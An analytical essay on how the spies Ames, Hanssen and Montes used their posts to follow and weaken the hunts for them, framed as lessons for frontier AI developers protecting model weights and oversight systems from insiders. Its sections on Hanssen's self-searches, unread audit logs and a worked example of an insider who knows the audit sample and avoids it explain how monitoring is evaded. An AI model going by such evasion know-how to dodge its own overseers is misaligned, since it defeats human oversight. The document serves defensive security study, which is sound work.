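# Insiders in the security function: what Ames, Hanssen and Montes imply for frontier AI developers

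## Ames, Hanssen and Montes: the posts they held

Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes were moles, employees of US intelligence agencies who spent years secretly working for foreign intelligence services. Ames worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Hanssen for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Montes for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the Pentagon. Ames and Hanssen held posts in counterintelligence, the work of detecting and defeating foreign spying, including by an agency's own staff.

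Their careers are relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have to guard their model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The companies also rely on oversight systems to learn what their staff and models are doing. These systems consist of logs, monitors, incident reports and evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. An insider, a person who misuses authorised access, could steal the weights or tamper with the records that would show the theft. Some of the people best placed to do both work in the security function, the people and systems that protect an organisation and detect wrongdoing inside it.

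### The three cases

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), Ames spent 31 years at the CIA and began spying in April 1985, when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and asked for $50,000. He served the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, and from 1991 its Russian successor. He may have received about $2.5 million. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994, and he pleaded guilty that April and received a life sentence. The CIA lost virtually all its sources working against the Soviet Union, ten of whom were executed.

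Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) dates his spying to 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001. He sold secrets first to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, and then to the KGB and its successor. The FBI arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he had to retire, and a court sentenced him to life in prison in May 2002. He and Ames both betrayed Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI. Ames gave their names to the KGB in June 1985, Hanssen confirmed them in October, and both officers were executed.

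Montes differed from Ames and Hanssen in both job and motive. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) recounts that Cuban intelligence recruited her in December 1984, while she was a paralegal at the Department of Justice. She joined the DIA in September 1985 and passed secrets to Cuba until the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage and received 25 years. She spied out of anger at US policy in Latin America, and told investigators that she would have refused any offer of pay.

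### The posts

The table draws on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence for Ames, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General for Hanssen and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General for Montes. Some of Hanssen's early dates are approximate.

| Spy | Dates | Post | Duties | What it let the holder see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Sept 1983 – autumn 1985 | Counterintelligence branch chief for Soviet operations, CIA headquarters | Judging whether Soviet sources were genuine, insecure or already exposed | All CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide; all plans against the KGB and GRU |
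| Ames | July 1986 – July 1989 | Branch chief, Rome | Soviet operations, among other things | True names of CIA agents, plans for meeting them, and their reports |
| Ames | Sept – Dec 1989 | Chief, Western Europe branch, Soviet–East European Division | Support for operations against Soviet and East European targets in the region | Virtually all the division's operations there |
| Ames | Dec 1989 – Aug 1990 | Chief, Czechoslovakia branch | Czechoslovak operations; also a seat on a promotion panel | Through the panel, names and personnel records of every operations officer of one middle grade |
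| Ames | Oct 1990 – Aug 1991 | Analysis Group, Counterintelligence Center | Counterintelligence analysis | Nearly all US double agent operations (agents under US control who only pretend to work for the other side) |
| Ames | Sept – Dec 1991 | Chief, KGB working group | A special study of the KGB | The division's staff and records, but no current operations |
| Ames | Dec 1991 – Feb 1994 | Counternarcotics Center | Narcotics intelligence | By computer, cables well outside his duties |
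| Hanssen | 1979 – early 1980s | Soviet counterintelligence, New York | Managing the office's counterintelligence database | The office's flow of counterintelligence information |
| Hanssen | Early 1980s | Budget Unit, FBI headquarters | Justifying budget requests to Congress | Sensitive material from every part of the Intelligence Division |
| Hanssen | To 1985 | Soviet Analytical Unit, first tour | Analysis of Soviet intelligence | The FBI's most sensitive human sources and technical operations against the Soviet Union |
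| Hanssen | Sept 1985 – Aug 1987 | Supervisor, technical surveillance squad, New York | Running a squad that largely ran itself | Surveillance work; much of what he sold in these years came from the Analytical Unit |
| Hanssen | 1987 – 1990 | Soviet Analytical Unit, second tour, as supervisor | Supervising analysts; debriefing a defector | Very broad access to Soviet cases |
| Hanssen | 1990 – Jan 1992 | Inspector's aide, then programme manager in the Soviet Section | Rating field offices; countering Soviet theft of technology | Inspection reports and field-office documents |
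| Hanssen | Jan 1992 – April 1994 | Chief, National Security Threat List Unit | Economic espionage and nuclear proliferation | Field offices' proposals for investigations |
| Hanssen | April 1994 – Feb 1995 | Computer squad, Washington Field Office | Computer projects, some for senior national security officials | Not itemised in public |
| Hanssen | Feb 1995 – Jan 2001 | FBI liaison at the State Department | A few hours' work a day, without supervision | Thousands of classified FBI documents through the case computer system |
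| Montes | Dec 1979 – Sept 1985 | Clerk, then paralegal, Department of Justice | Deciding which records the public could have | Particular documents, when a request called for them |
| Montes | Sept 1985 – 1990 | DIA analyst, El Salvador and Guatemala | Assessing armed forces and politics | Intelligence on her countries, up to Top Secret and beyond |
| Montes | 1990 – Feb 1993 | DIA analyst, Nicaragua | The same | The same, for Nicaragua |
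| Montes | Feb 1993 – Sept 2001 | DIA analyst, Cuba | Assessing Cuba's forces and politics; briefing senior officials | US knowledge of Cuba's military, plus several specially restricted programmes |

Of Ames's posts, the 1983 one matters most. His branch checked whether Soviet officers secretly working for the CIA were genuine or KGB plants, whether their cases had security problems, and whether the KGB had found them out. Nobody can do that job without the files. Agencies normally limit the damage one person can do through need to know, the rule that people see only the information their work requires, whatever their clearance. Here the rule gave little protection, because the work required almost everything. At a single meeting on 13 June 1985, Ames handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. Seven years later, while working in the Counternarcotics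 Center, he wrote to his handlers, "My lack of access frustrates me".

Hanssen's posts were less prestigious, but several gave him broad access to information. As a budget officer, he had to learn what was in the whole programme so that he could explain it to Congress. He also managed a database in New York, a job that the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General describes as putting him at the centre of the information flow. He told the investigators that he had found his second tour in the Soviet Analytical Unit "overwhelmingly attractive" because of the breadth of its access.

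Ames and Hanssen could reach more than their job titles suggest, though, partly because of weak controls that any employee could have exploited. Before he held any counterintelligence post in New York, Hanssen was on a criminal squad there and spent hours in the office's closed file room reading Soviet espionage files. He had no need to know what was in them, but he worked out who some of the FBI's best sources were. When the FBI searched Ames's office in June 1993, it found about 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his narcotics work.

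Montes fits the pattern only in part. She was an analyst, never a security officer, and her job did not include catching spies. Her position gave her access to what the US military knew about Cuba and what it might do there, the subject her handlers cared about most. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, she belonged to a group looking for new ways of targeting Cuba and helped to frame the national directives that set what US human sources should collect on the island. After Cuban fighters shot down two aircraft of the exile group Brothers to the Rescue in February 1996, she spent about two weeks with the Pentagon task force dealing with the crisis. From early 1999 she gained access to several special access programmes, which have tighter restrictions than ordinary Top Secret material. The list of her accesses runs to two pages, but the programme names are blacked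 out, so the public cannot fully judge how significant her access was.

The DIA cleared Montes for some of the most closely held intelligence in February 1986, four months before her background investigation was complete, because it had few analysts to spare for El Salvador. After that she hardly needed to break a rule to see what she wanted. She assumed that the agency could trace her computer use, so she searched only for topics that her work would explain. She memorised what she read and wrote it down afterwards rather than carrying documents out. Need-to-know rules did limit her access once, at the Department of Justice, where she could read a classified document only when a task called for it, and she responded by looking for another job.

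Spies may seek out such posts or decide to spy after getting them, and the three cases differ on this. Ames had run his branch for 19 months before he approached the Soviets, a decision he blamed on debt. By then, the CIA's counterintelligence staff had recommended moving him to a less sensitive position because he planned to marry a foreign national. The head of the Directorate of Operations, the CIA's clandestine service, accepted the recommendation, but Ames stayed in his post. Hanssen had tried to get counterintelligence work from his first FBI posting, arranged a transfer to it within six months of reaching New York, and volunteered to the GRU eight months after that. Montes joined the DIA in order to spy. She always denied that the Cubans had sent her there, but her lawyer said during plea negotiations that they had directed her to the agency and helped with her application.

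### Three advantages of a post

The most obvious advantage a post can give a spy is access to secrets, and Ames, Hanssen and Montes all had it. A post can also give a spy knowledge of how the agency catches spies, and the trust or authority to influence an inquiry. These two advantages are easily confused with access, but a person can have a great deal of access without either.

Ames had more professional knowledge of spy-catching than either of the others. His branch looked for signs that the KGB had discovered a source, which are the same signs that lead investigators to suspect a mole. In August and September 1985 he was also one of three CIA officers who questioned Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who had just defected. Yurchenko's information exposed a former CIA employee, Edward Lee Howard, as a Soviet spy. Ames attended 20 of the sessions and told the KGB everything Yurchenko was revealing.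 He knew that the KGB officers the CIA had recruited were the most likely to expose him, and he betrayed them partly for that reason.

Still, an insider can work near investigators without knowing what they are doing. In October 1990 Ames moved into the Counterintelligence Center, which also housed the small team looking for the cause of the 1985 losses. One of the team's investigators had been looking into Ames's finances, on and off, since November 1989. When the CIA re-examined his background in 1991, Ames took it for a routine check.

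Hanssen learned from reading other people's cases. He disclosed to the KGB an FBI analysis of possible Soviet penetrations, applications for wiretaps, and the investigation of Felix Bloch, a State Department official whom the FBI suspected of spying. While working at the State Department, he could search the FBI's case system for his own name. He used what he knew in one important way, by never telling his Russian handlers who he was, so that a defector could not name him. But he was careless in other ways, such as putting KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, a block from FBI headquarters. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General flatly rejects the idea that he was a "master spy".

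Montes knew much less about investigations, and little of what she knew came from her work as an analyst. At the Department of Justice she had handled requests for government records and had heard FBI and CIA officials argue over what to release. In March 1992 she used that experience to request her own security file from the DIA under the Privacy Act. The agency gave her all the investigative material in it, and she photographed the reports for the Cubans, who were less interested in the contents than in the fact that an American official could get such a file. Other employees had the same right, so her DIA post gave her no special access to the file. She relied on the Cubans to keep her meetings and messages secure.

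Authority over an inquiry is the rarest of the three advantages, and Ames came closest to it. In the autumn of 1985, as sources began to disappear, the counterintelligence element of his own division examined each loss. Ames had just left for language training, but if he had stayed a few months longer, he might have helped investigate the losses he had caused. After he returned from Rome in 1989, he offered to set up a group to review all the CIA's Soviet cases from a counterintelligence point of view. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counts this among his attempts to regain access to the most sensitive cases, but it would also have given him a say over the inquiry.

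From March 1984, with the approval of his supervisor and the FBI, Ames met Soviet embassy officials to help a CIA field office assess them as possible sources. One of the officials he was supposed to be assessing became his go-between with the KGB. Senior managers in his division later said they had not known of these meetings and would have forbidden them, given how much he knew.

Hanssen had credibility on technical matters. While he was chief of the National Security Threat List Unit, he broke into the computers of colleagues and supervisors, became afraid, and reported the break-in himself as a demonstration of poor security. Nobody questioned his explanation, even though he was not well regarded. During his second tour in the Soviet Analytical Unit, he had disclosed sensitive information to a defector, and his colleagues tried informally to keep secrets from him, but this did little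 to limit his access. Ames's managers at the Counterintelligence Center also knew of doubts about him and considered the risk "manageable". Both men had access because of their positions, and they kept it after losing the personal trust of others.

Montes, by contrast, had an excellent reputation but no authority over any investigation. Her supervisors gave her the highest ratings, and the Director of Central Intelligence awarded her one of his highest honours for her work on Cuba. Her standing did not prevent an inquiry when a colleague reported his suspicions in April 1996. A DIA special agent interviewed her that November, found her answers satisfactory and could not substantiate the report. She had no part in conducting that inquiry or the one that caught her. She told investigators that nobody at the DIA had warned her, and that she realised she was being followed only in the week before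 her arrest.

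## How the spies followed the search for them

In the last years of his career, Hanssen could check from his own desk whether the FBI suspected him. In October 1995 the bureau introduced the Automated Case Support system (ACS), a set of databases containing the investigative files and indexes for its criminal and intelligence cases. Users logged on with a personal number and password and could search for documents containing a given word or phrase. The FBI gave Hanssen a computer connected to ACS for his liaison job at the State Department.

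### Searching for himself

The FBI later reviewed Hanssen's searches. Special Agent Stefan Pluta's *Hanssen affidavit* (2001), which the bureau used to seek an arrest warrant, gives examples from 35 dates between July 1997 and January 2001. The earliest is a search for his surname. On 30 July 1998 he searched for his full name, his house number and street, and "dead drop", a hiding place where a spy and his handlers leave packages for each other without meeting. In August 1999 he searched for "Foxstone", a park within about a mile of his house. A sign there was a signal site for one of his drops.

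These searches covered two ways the FBI might be closing in. It might have opened a file on him, which would probably contain his name or address, or it might have found one of his hiding places without knowing who used it, in which case searching for his name would turn up nothing. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, which the Attorney General set up after the arrest, reported in *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) that he scanned the bureau's systems before leaving material at a drop, to see whether the FBI had identified the place. He also looked in administrative files for signs that the FBI had assigned people to watch his drops, and his searches for "CCTV and Virginia" probably had the same purpose. He looked up the names of agents on the espionage squads and the code names of their investigations as well.

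On 13 November 2000, the month of his last successful exchange with the Russians, Hanssen searched for "dead drop" only in documents dated since 1 October, which would show him what was new. Twelve of the 35 search dates fall before July 1999, when the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General says he got back in touch with the Russians. (The Commission says October.) So he looked for signs of suspicion for nearly two years when he was not spying.

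Hanssen did all this with an ordinary user's rights. The Commission found no sign that he had a system administrator's powers or had hacked into any files in ACS. His rank gave him some extra access, since a supervisor at headquarters could open cases that were normally open only to the field office where they began. His knowledge of the FBI probably helped him more. The search engine ignored certain words, including "Secret", so he searched for programmes and people he knew. Staff who restricted a document often summarised it in an unrestricted description field, and Hanssen found these summaries "very revealing". Some documents were filed twice, restricted in the case file but open in an administrative one.

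### Finding the mole hunt

In the spring of 1999, Hanssen came across documents in ACS from the FBI's most important Russian espionage investigation, the hunt for a mole who turned out to be Hanssen himself. The FBI had not meant to put them there. Counterespionage staff distrusted ACS and generally kept their files out of it, but not everyone who handled their papers knew this. The Commission describes one lead that went to a field office, where new agents followed the bureau's general rule and uploaded the information without restricting access. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General blames the exposure of the mole hunt on similar failures of training, human error and too little concern for secrecy.

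Within a day of finding the case, Hanssen had used details in the file to work out the true name of the suspect, a CIA officer whom the FBI later exonerated. When he learned that the FBI had removed its surveillance devices from the man's home, and saw that nobody was adding documents to the file, he concluded that the investigation was over. That was also a warning, because the FBI might now look elsewhere, possibly at him. His conclusion was fairly accurate, though prosecutors were still considering the case against the CIA officer when the FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000.

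Hanssen went back to spying after he discovered a mole hunt. The inspectors give the discovery as one reason for his return and his debts as the other. He said that he wanted to warn the KGB and so "save" the CIA suspect, and that the case offered him the excitement he craved. Knowing that the FBI was looking at someone else may also have reassured him, though that is an inference. He later mailed the Russians the true names of several people under investigation for espionage.

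However, Hanssen could not tell from an empty search result whether nobody suspected him or investigators were keeping their papers out of the system. The FBI opened its investigation of him in late 2000. On 3 January 2001 he searched for "Robert Hanssen" again. Later that month, after the FBI had lured him back to headquarters with a new job so that it could watch him more easily, he searched for "espionage", "dead drop" and "Foxstone". The Commission thinks he never found the investigation. He later claimed he had come to believe that someone had put a tracking device in his car, but he still went to his last drop.

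### Earlier inquiries

Hanssen had kept track of investigations before ACS existed. In 1991 the FBI and CIA set up a joint unit to work out who had betrayed their Soviet sources, and the FBI created a squad in Washington to pursue its leads. Hanssen knew about the search, and in December he collected $12,000 from the KGB and broke off contact.

Hanssen told investigators that he stopped spying out of guilt, after confessing to Catholic priests. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General doubts this, because the new mole hunt and the fall of the Soviet Union both increased his risk of exposure. The scepticism seems fair, but because the two events coincided, the timing alone cannot show how much the hunt contributed to his decision.

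Hanssen seems to have been less careful in 1993. That July he approached a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building. He said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB as "Ramon Garcia", and offered the officer a package describing double agent cases. The officer refused it. The Russian government protested, believing the approach was an official provocation, and the FBI opened an investigation to identify the man in the garage.

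Hanssen followed that investigation on the FBI's computers. The Commission says he used ACS, but ACS came online more than two years after the approach, so he must have used an older system at first or started looking later. The Russians had told investigators that the man who made the approach called himself a disaffected FBI agent, and Hanssen had asked colleagues to run computer searches on the officer. By watching the case, he could learn whether anyone was connecting these facts, but nobody did.

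### Why nobody noticed

ACS recorded what each user retrieved. The FBI had the audit function that Justice Department regulations required, but it reviewed the audit trail only after an allegation of wrongdoing. This helped Hanssen, because his searches were among the best evidence against him and the FBI would not look at them until it had other evidence.

The system had a second alarm, called a "silent hit." Some classes of case, including those about foreign counterintelligence sources, were invisible to users without access. If such a user searched for one, the system notified the agent in charge, who had a reason to care about the warning. But this worked only if staff had restricted the case, and many did not know how, or did not know that they could. The FBI later found that Hanssen had opened about 500 documents that it should have restricted more tightly. The alarm also required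 an existing case, so Hanssen's searches for his own name could not trigger it while the FBI had no case on him.

The Commission found the same neglect in other FBI systems. Some lacked the resources for the audits that the rules required, and where audits took place, staff reviewed the logs sporadically if at all. Yet the logs were good, and after Hanssen's arrest the FBI used them to identify thousands of files that he had downloaded or kept on screen long enough to read. They also showed more than twenty searches for members of the Clinton family and at least one for the FBI's director, Louis Freeh.

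Reviewers may look at a suspicious act and not recognise it. FBI computer specialists found a password-breaking program on Hanssen's machine at the State Department, wrote up the incident and referred it to the official in charge of security programmes. Hanssen said he had wanted to connect a colour printer and could not reach the administrator who had the password. The FBI took no action against him. Searches for his own drop sites would have been harder to explain, but a reviewer would have had to know that the places were drop sites.

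### An illustration of what sampling could do

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an independent reviewer reads 1 search in 1,000, chosen at random, and recognises half of the improper ones he reads. His probability of catching any given improper search is then 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 0.0005. If an insider makes 2,000 improper searches, and whether each one is caught is independent of the others, the reviewer misses them all with probability 0.9995^2000, or about 37%, and catches at least one with probability of about 63%. An insider could plausibly make that many, since the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General puts Hanssen's improper searches in the thousands.

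The result depends on the insider not knowing which searches the reviewer will read. If he knows because he helps to run the audit or can see its settings, he can make his improper searches only where nobody will look, and the probability of catching him falls towards zero. If he fails to avoid 1 in 100 of the sampled searches, that probability is about 1%. Reading five times as many searches would raise the probability of catching an ordinary user from 63% to over 99%, but would raise the probability of catching this insider only from 1% to about 5%.

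The 63% is probably too high, because a reviewer's failures are unlikely to be independent. He may not know what a spy's searches look like, in which case he will miss all of them. If the chance that he knows is one half, the probability of a catch drops to about 43%. Any searches the insider makes beyond the first few thousand hardly raise that probability, since it can never exceed 50%.

Sampling is also poor at catching rare events. Pluta's affidavit gives about 80 searches as examples, and a reviewer working at the rate above would have had only about a 4% chance of catching even one of them. A rule that flagged users who searched for their own names would have caught the first, on 25 July 1997, two years before Hanssen went back to spying. Some employees would have innocent reasons for looking themselves up, so a flag could only have started an inquiry. In 2003 the inspectors recommended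 that the FBI audit its systems for employees checking whether they were under investigation.

### What Ames could predict

Ames relied on knowing which checks the CIA made and which it had dropped. In June 1985 he wrapped between five and seven pounds of classified messages in plastic bags and carried them out of headquarters. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he knew that the agency no longer examined packages that employees took out. Anyone who left the building with a bag could have learned this, even without a counterintelligence post.

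Ames also prepared for questions about money. He usually split his cash into deposits of less than $10,000 to avoid the reports that banks had to make about larger ones. After paying $540,000 in cash for a house in 1989, he had a notarised letter drawn up to make the money look like a gift from his mother-in-law. He expected someone at the CIA to ask him about it eventually, but nobody did. He had not avoided every report, though. When a CIA investigator asked the Treasury about him, its records showed three large transactions, including a $13,000 cash deposit in 1985.

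The CIA's schedule for security checks helped both Ames and the investigators. The agency gave employees polygraph tests, which look for signs of deception in the body's reactions to questions, about every five years. Ames had taken one in 1986 and could expect another in 1991. In the autumn of 1990 the investigators looking into his finances wanted to test him, but they waited for the routine test because they feared that an unscheduled one would alert him. The test did not alert him, but to keep it looking routine, the examiners asked only the usual questions about money and nothing about the house or the spending that had made the investigators suspicious.

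Ames was much worse at judging how the mole hunt was going. In September 1987 he wrote to the KGB from Rome that the Clayton Lonetree case would draw attention away from himself. Lonetree, a US Marine guard, had admitted to a relationship with the KGB in Moscow, but by the end of August most of the CIA's investigators had decided that he did not explain their losses.

In November 1991 the joint CIA and FBI unit interviewed Ames, along with many other employees. The interviewers did not say they suspected anyone, but they were plainly reviewing the losses of 1985 and 1986. Ames twice volunteered that he had once left his safe unlocked, with case histories and the combinations of other safes inside. He seems to have been offering an innocent explanation for the losses, but the Committee thinks this made the interviewers more suspicious. By March 1993 the unit had compelling evidence against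 him, yet that month he still told the Russians that he had "no indications that anything is wrong or suspected".

### What Montes knew

The record for Montes is thinner. The published version of the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's review redacts the section on the analysts' computer system, so the public cannot tell whether she ever used it to look herself up. She openly requested her own security file in 1992, which is the closest thing on record to such a search.

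When the DIA's special agent interviewed Montes in November 1996, she at first assumed that the interview was part of a regular review of her security clearance, for which she had filled in the forms that August. She relaxed when she realised that the agent was asking about the shooting down of the two exile aircraft, although that incident had prompted her colleague's report.

In 2001, while the FBI gathered evidence against Montes, defense officials looked for ways to reduce her access without alerting her. Even after she noticed that people were following her, she did not run. She said she "couldn't have given up on the people" she was helping.

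### Deterrence and recklessness

Hanssen told his debriefers that he "would never have done it" had he believed he ran a very great risk of detection. But he was explaining himself after his arrest, and he also called his obsession with espionage an "addiction". The risks he took in the garage in 1993 were far greater than any he had taken before. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General accepts that the lack of deterrence played a significant role, but judges that the personality he brought to the FBI probably did more to start him spying than anything that happened to him there. When asked which security measure would have deterred him most, Hanssen chose meaningful financial disclosure, which the FBI never required of him.

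Hanssen's narrower claim to the Commission is easier to believe. He said that if the FBI had been monitoring computer use, he "probably wouldn't have been making the kind of queries" that he made. Montes kept her searches within her work for this reason. She could still spy, because her work covered most of what Cuba wanted to know. Hanssen's job at the State Department gave him little reason to look at espionage cases, so the same caution would have kept him from getting most of what he sold in his last two years.

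Ames said something similar about the polygraph. He thought he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 if he had known that the CIA would test him the following year. When he learned of the test, he was "very anxious and tremendously worried". During it he reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him, but the examiner accepted his explanation and passed him. Ames said that passing gave him confidence.

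One objection to treating Hanssen's searches as an advantage of his position is that they were reckless. He typed his own name, address and drop sites into a system that recorded every retrieval under his personal log-on, and any competent reviewer who saw the results would have wanted an explanation. The inspectors list the searches among his reckless acts, along with his use of an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the KGB in 1986.

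The searches put Hanssen at risk only if somebody read the logs, though, and for more than three years nobody did. He was well placed to judge that risk, and in November 2000 he wrote to the Russians, "Generally speaking you overestimate the FBI's capacity to interdict you". Announcing that the bureau audits its computers is unlikely to have much effect on someone who has worked around its security for twenty years and seen how little happens when people break the rules, though it might frighten an employee who doesn't know whether the announcement is true.

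The objection is partly right. Hanssen could not erase the record of his searches, so a single review at any time would have exposed everything he had typed up to then. He was gambling on what the FBI would do in future as well as on what it was already doing. His searches for the Clintons added to the danger and apparently did nothing to protect him. A more disciplined insider with the same knowledge would have made fewer searches, with vaguer terms, leaving much less for a reviewer to find.

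## How the spies weakened the means of catching them

Hanssen's searches let him follow the hunt for a mole but did not hinder it. Other things he and Ames did made it harder for the FBI and CIA to catch them. The deadliest was betraying people who might have exposed them.

### Betraying possible witnesses

Moles have good reason to fear the staff of the service they secretly work for. The KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko exposed Edward Lee Howard, and Hanssen probably owed his arrest to somebody on the Russian side. According to the *Government Proffer in Support of Detention* (2001), the U.S. filing that asked a court to keep Hanssen in custody, prosecutors had the contents of his letters to the KGB, a recording of him speaking to a KGB contact, and a plastic bag from one of his drops with two of his fingerprints on it.

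In his first sale, in April 1985, Ames told the KGB about two or three Soviets who had offered to help the CIA but who, the CIA believed, were really under KGB control. He considered the information "essentially valueless" and did not mean to put any real source at risk. On 17 May the KGB paid him the $50,000 he had asked for. From then on, any KGB officer who was secretly helping the Americans might hear about him and report him. On 13 June he handed over documents identifying more than ten important sources, although the KGB had neither asked for them nor promised him more money. The CIA Inspector General, who investigated the case in 1994, concluded that Ames had seen there was no turning back and betrayed the agency's sources to protect himself.

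Ames admitted that self-protection was part of his reasoning, but he also gave other explanations. He told the chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it was as if he had been "sleepwalking" in the weeks before the June meeting. He also said he had been convinced the KGB would give him as much money as he could ever use. Self-protection explains why he would give up KGB officers, but not the scale of what he did. He later acknowledged giving the Soviets information on more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases, and most of the people involved can hardly have been in a position to expose him.

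When Hanssen volunteered to the KGB in October 1985, he named Motorin and Martynov, as Ames had done in June. Both Hanssen and Ames also named a third source, Yuzhin, who went to prison. Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* states that Hanssen betrayed the three men "expressly in order to enhance his own security". The U.S. government notes that he could not have known that Ames had already named them. Hanssen and Ames therefore seem to have seen the same danger independently. But Motorin and Martynov were also the FBI's most important Soviet sources, so a volunteer who wanted to prove his value would probably have named them anyway.

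The loss of so many sources left the CIA and FBI with few people to ask about what had gone wrong. In January 1987 the head of Soviet counterintelligence in Ames's old division wrote that he knew of no remaining Soviet case that was producing anything worthwhile. That year the two agencies began trying to recruit Soviet intelligence officers who might know the cause of the losses. They continued until Ames's arrest in 1994, with results that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls relatively marginal.

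The betrayals also endangered Ames, because so many arrests in so short a time pointed to a leak. One CIA officer said the Soviets were "wrapping up our cases with reckless abandon". The agency's spy-catchers had assumed that the KGB would never put a recruit at risk like this. Ames's handlers told him they regretted it but believed the political leadership had felt it had little choice.

Hanssen was harder to detect because Ames had betrayed some of the same people. After catching Ames, the FBI had a true explanation for the loss of Motorin and Martynov that did not involve Hanssen. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), published by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General four years before Hanssen's arrest, attributes the losses of 1985 and 1986 to Ames.

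### Betraying inquiries

Hanssen told the KGB about the Felix Bloch investigation, and the KGB warned Bloch, which according to Pluta completely compromised the inquiry. The warning helped Bloch more than it helped Hanssen. Hanssen had more to gain from telling the KGB which of its methods were safe from FBI surveillance, since his exchanges with the Russians depended on avoiding that surveillance.

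Besides the FBI's report on possible Soviet penetrations, Hanssen handed over a study of KGB attempts to recruit CIA staff. Such documents could show the KGB which of its operations the Americans had noticed and where their evidence was weak. Ames tried something similar in August 1992. He left the Russians a package containing the US conclusions about Russian bugging of the American embassy in Moscow and the CIA's plans for recruiting Russian officials. They did not collect it, so he took it back the next day and wrote that he would leave it again in September. With those plans, the Russians could have watched the people the CIA hoped to approach, any of whom might one day have exposed Ames.

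The public documents do not support the popular story, at least in its usual form, that the FBI assigned Hanssen to hunt for a mole who was Hanssen himself. Pluta's affidavit lists Hanssen's posts by date and describes none of them as an assignment to find a mole. When an FBI task force looked into the loss of Motorin and Martynov in 1986 and 1987, Hanssen was supervising a squad in New York. He moved to the Soviet Analytical Unit at headquarters in August 1987, a month before the task force issued its final report.

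While Hanssen was in that unit, the FBI did two studies that dealt with possible moles. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General describes both but does not say that Hanssen worked on either. The first reviewed old allegations that the Soviets had penetrated the FBI. The team took the allegations in date order and had reached only the 1960s by late 1988. The FBI abandoned the project in the summer of 1989, before the team got to the losses of the 1980s. If Hanssen contributed to this review, he was studying allegations from before he joined the bureau.

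The second study, which the FBI finished in November 1988, examined more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986. Hanssen had betrayed most of the significant ones, so if he took part in the study, the popular story would be close to the truth. The inspectors' public summary does not mention him taking part, but it is 31 pages long and the full report is 674, so the omission does not settle the question. The evidence does show that he worked in a unit that supported investigations of Soviet intelligence, and that he gave the KGB at least one FBI report about moles.

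### The expert's excuse

The FBI twice learned that Hanssen had tampered with computer security, and both times it accepted a technical explanation. The first incident was the break-in he reported as a demonstration of poor security. He had reached highly sensitive documents about Soviet counterintelligence on the hard drives of colleagues and supervisors. His excuse was convincing because the security flaw was real.

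An honest tester and a thief can leave much the same traces on a computer, so it is easier to tell them apart by checking whether they had permission beforehand. An honest tester normally would, and could prove the point by opening a harmless file. Hanssen told his managers only after he had broken in, and he opened some of the material a Russian spy would most want. Nobody pressed him on why he hadn't asked first or why he chose that material.

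The second incident was the password-breaking program that Hanssen said he needed to connect a printer. The bureau recorded neither incident in his personnel or security file. An official who checked those files when the program was discovered would have found no mention of the earlier break-in, and two such incidents would have been much harder to explain than one.

Hanssen's reputation made these excuses plausible. He had helped set up the counterintelligence database in New York, designed a system for ranking cases that the FBI was still using in 2003, and sat on a committee that coordinated technical projects. In January 2001 the FBI used this reputation against him by inventing a job involving computer security to bring him back to headquarters.

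Still, Hanssen's expertise explains only part of the FBI's leniency. While he was unit chief, he also told British intelligence about a highly sensitive FBI investigation after his managers had decided not to share it. He had no technical excuse for this disclosure, and it hurt his chances of promotion, but the FBI did not record it in his file either. Even a less expert employee might have got away with a lot of misconduct at an agency that kept such poor records of it.

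Ames's professional cover was different. The CIA had approved his meetings with Soviet embassy officials, so his lunches with Sergey Chuvakhin, his go-between with the KGB, looked like work. He wrote reports on some of the lunches. A CIA official later testified that Ames had to make the contact look promising enough to continue, but not so promising that a colleague would want to take it over.

By July 1985 Ames had stopped filing formal reports on his meetings with Chuvakhin. He told the CIA Inspector General that he stopped deliberately because full and timely reports might have revealed contradictions or led his superiors to end the meetings. The FBI asked the CIA two or three times for the missing reports. In 1986 CIA headquarters told the FBI that Ames had had three brief contacts with Chuvakhin. The FBI eventually identified more than 14 contacts that took place between May 1985 and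 July 1986.

Ames did the same in Rome, where a Soviet embassy official named Aleksey Khrenkov took over as go-between. He left many of their meetings unreported and played down Khrenkov's potential to his superiors. A subordinate became suspicious, searched the office's database and concluded that reports were missing, but she did not tell any senior manager.

However, Ames could not control the records that other people kept. The FBI's Washington Field Office had its own information about Chuvakhin's contacts. In August 1992 a CIA investigator checked Ames's bank deposits against the dates of the meetings and found that he had usually paid in large sums of cash on the next business day. This was the most compelling circumstantial evidence against him. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that it had been in the files since 1987 and 1988, when nobody asked for it.

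The public record contains nothing comparable for Montes. The nearest parallel is her request for her own security file, which did not obstruct an investigation. But parts of the official review of her case are still secret, so this is only weak evidence that she did nothing similar.

### How the CIA explained its losses

In the autumn of 1985, counterintelligence officers in Ames's old division analysed each lost case separately. William Casey, the director of the CIA, also seems to have asked a senior official to review the cases. The official concluded in a memorandum that problems within each case could explain its failure. CIA staff said the cases contained the "seeds of their own destruction".

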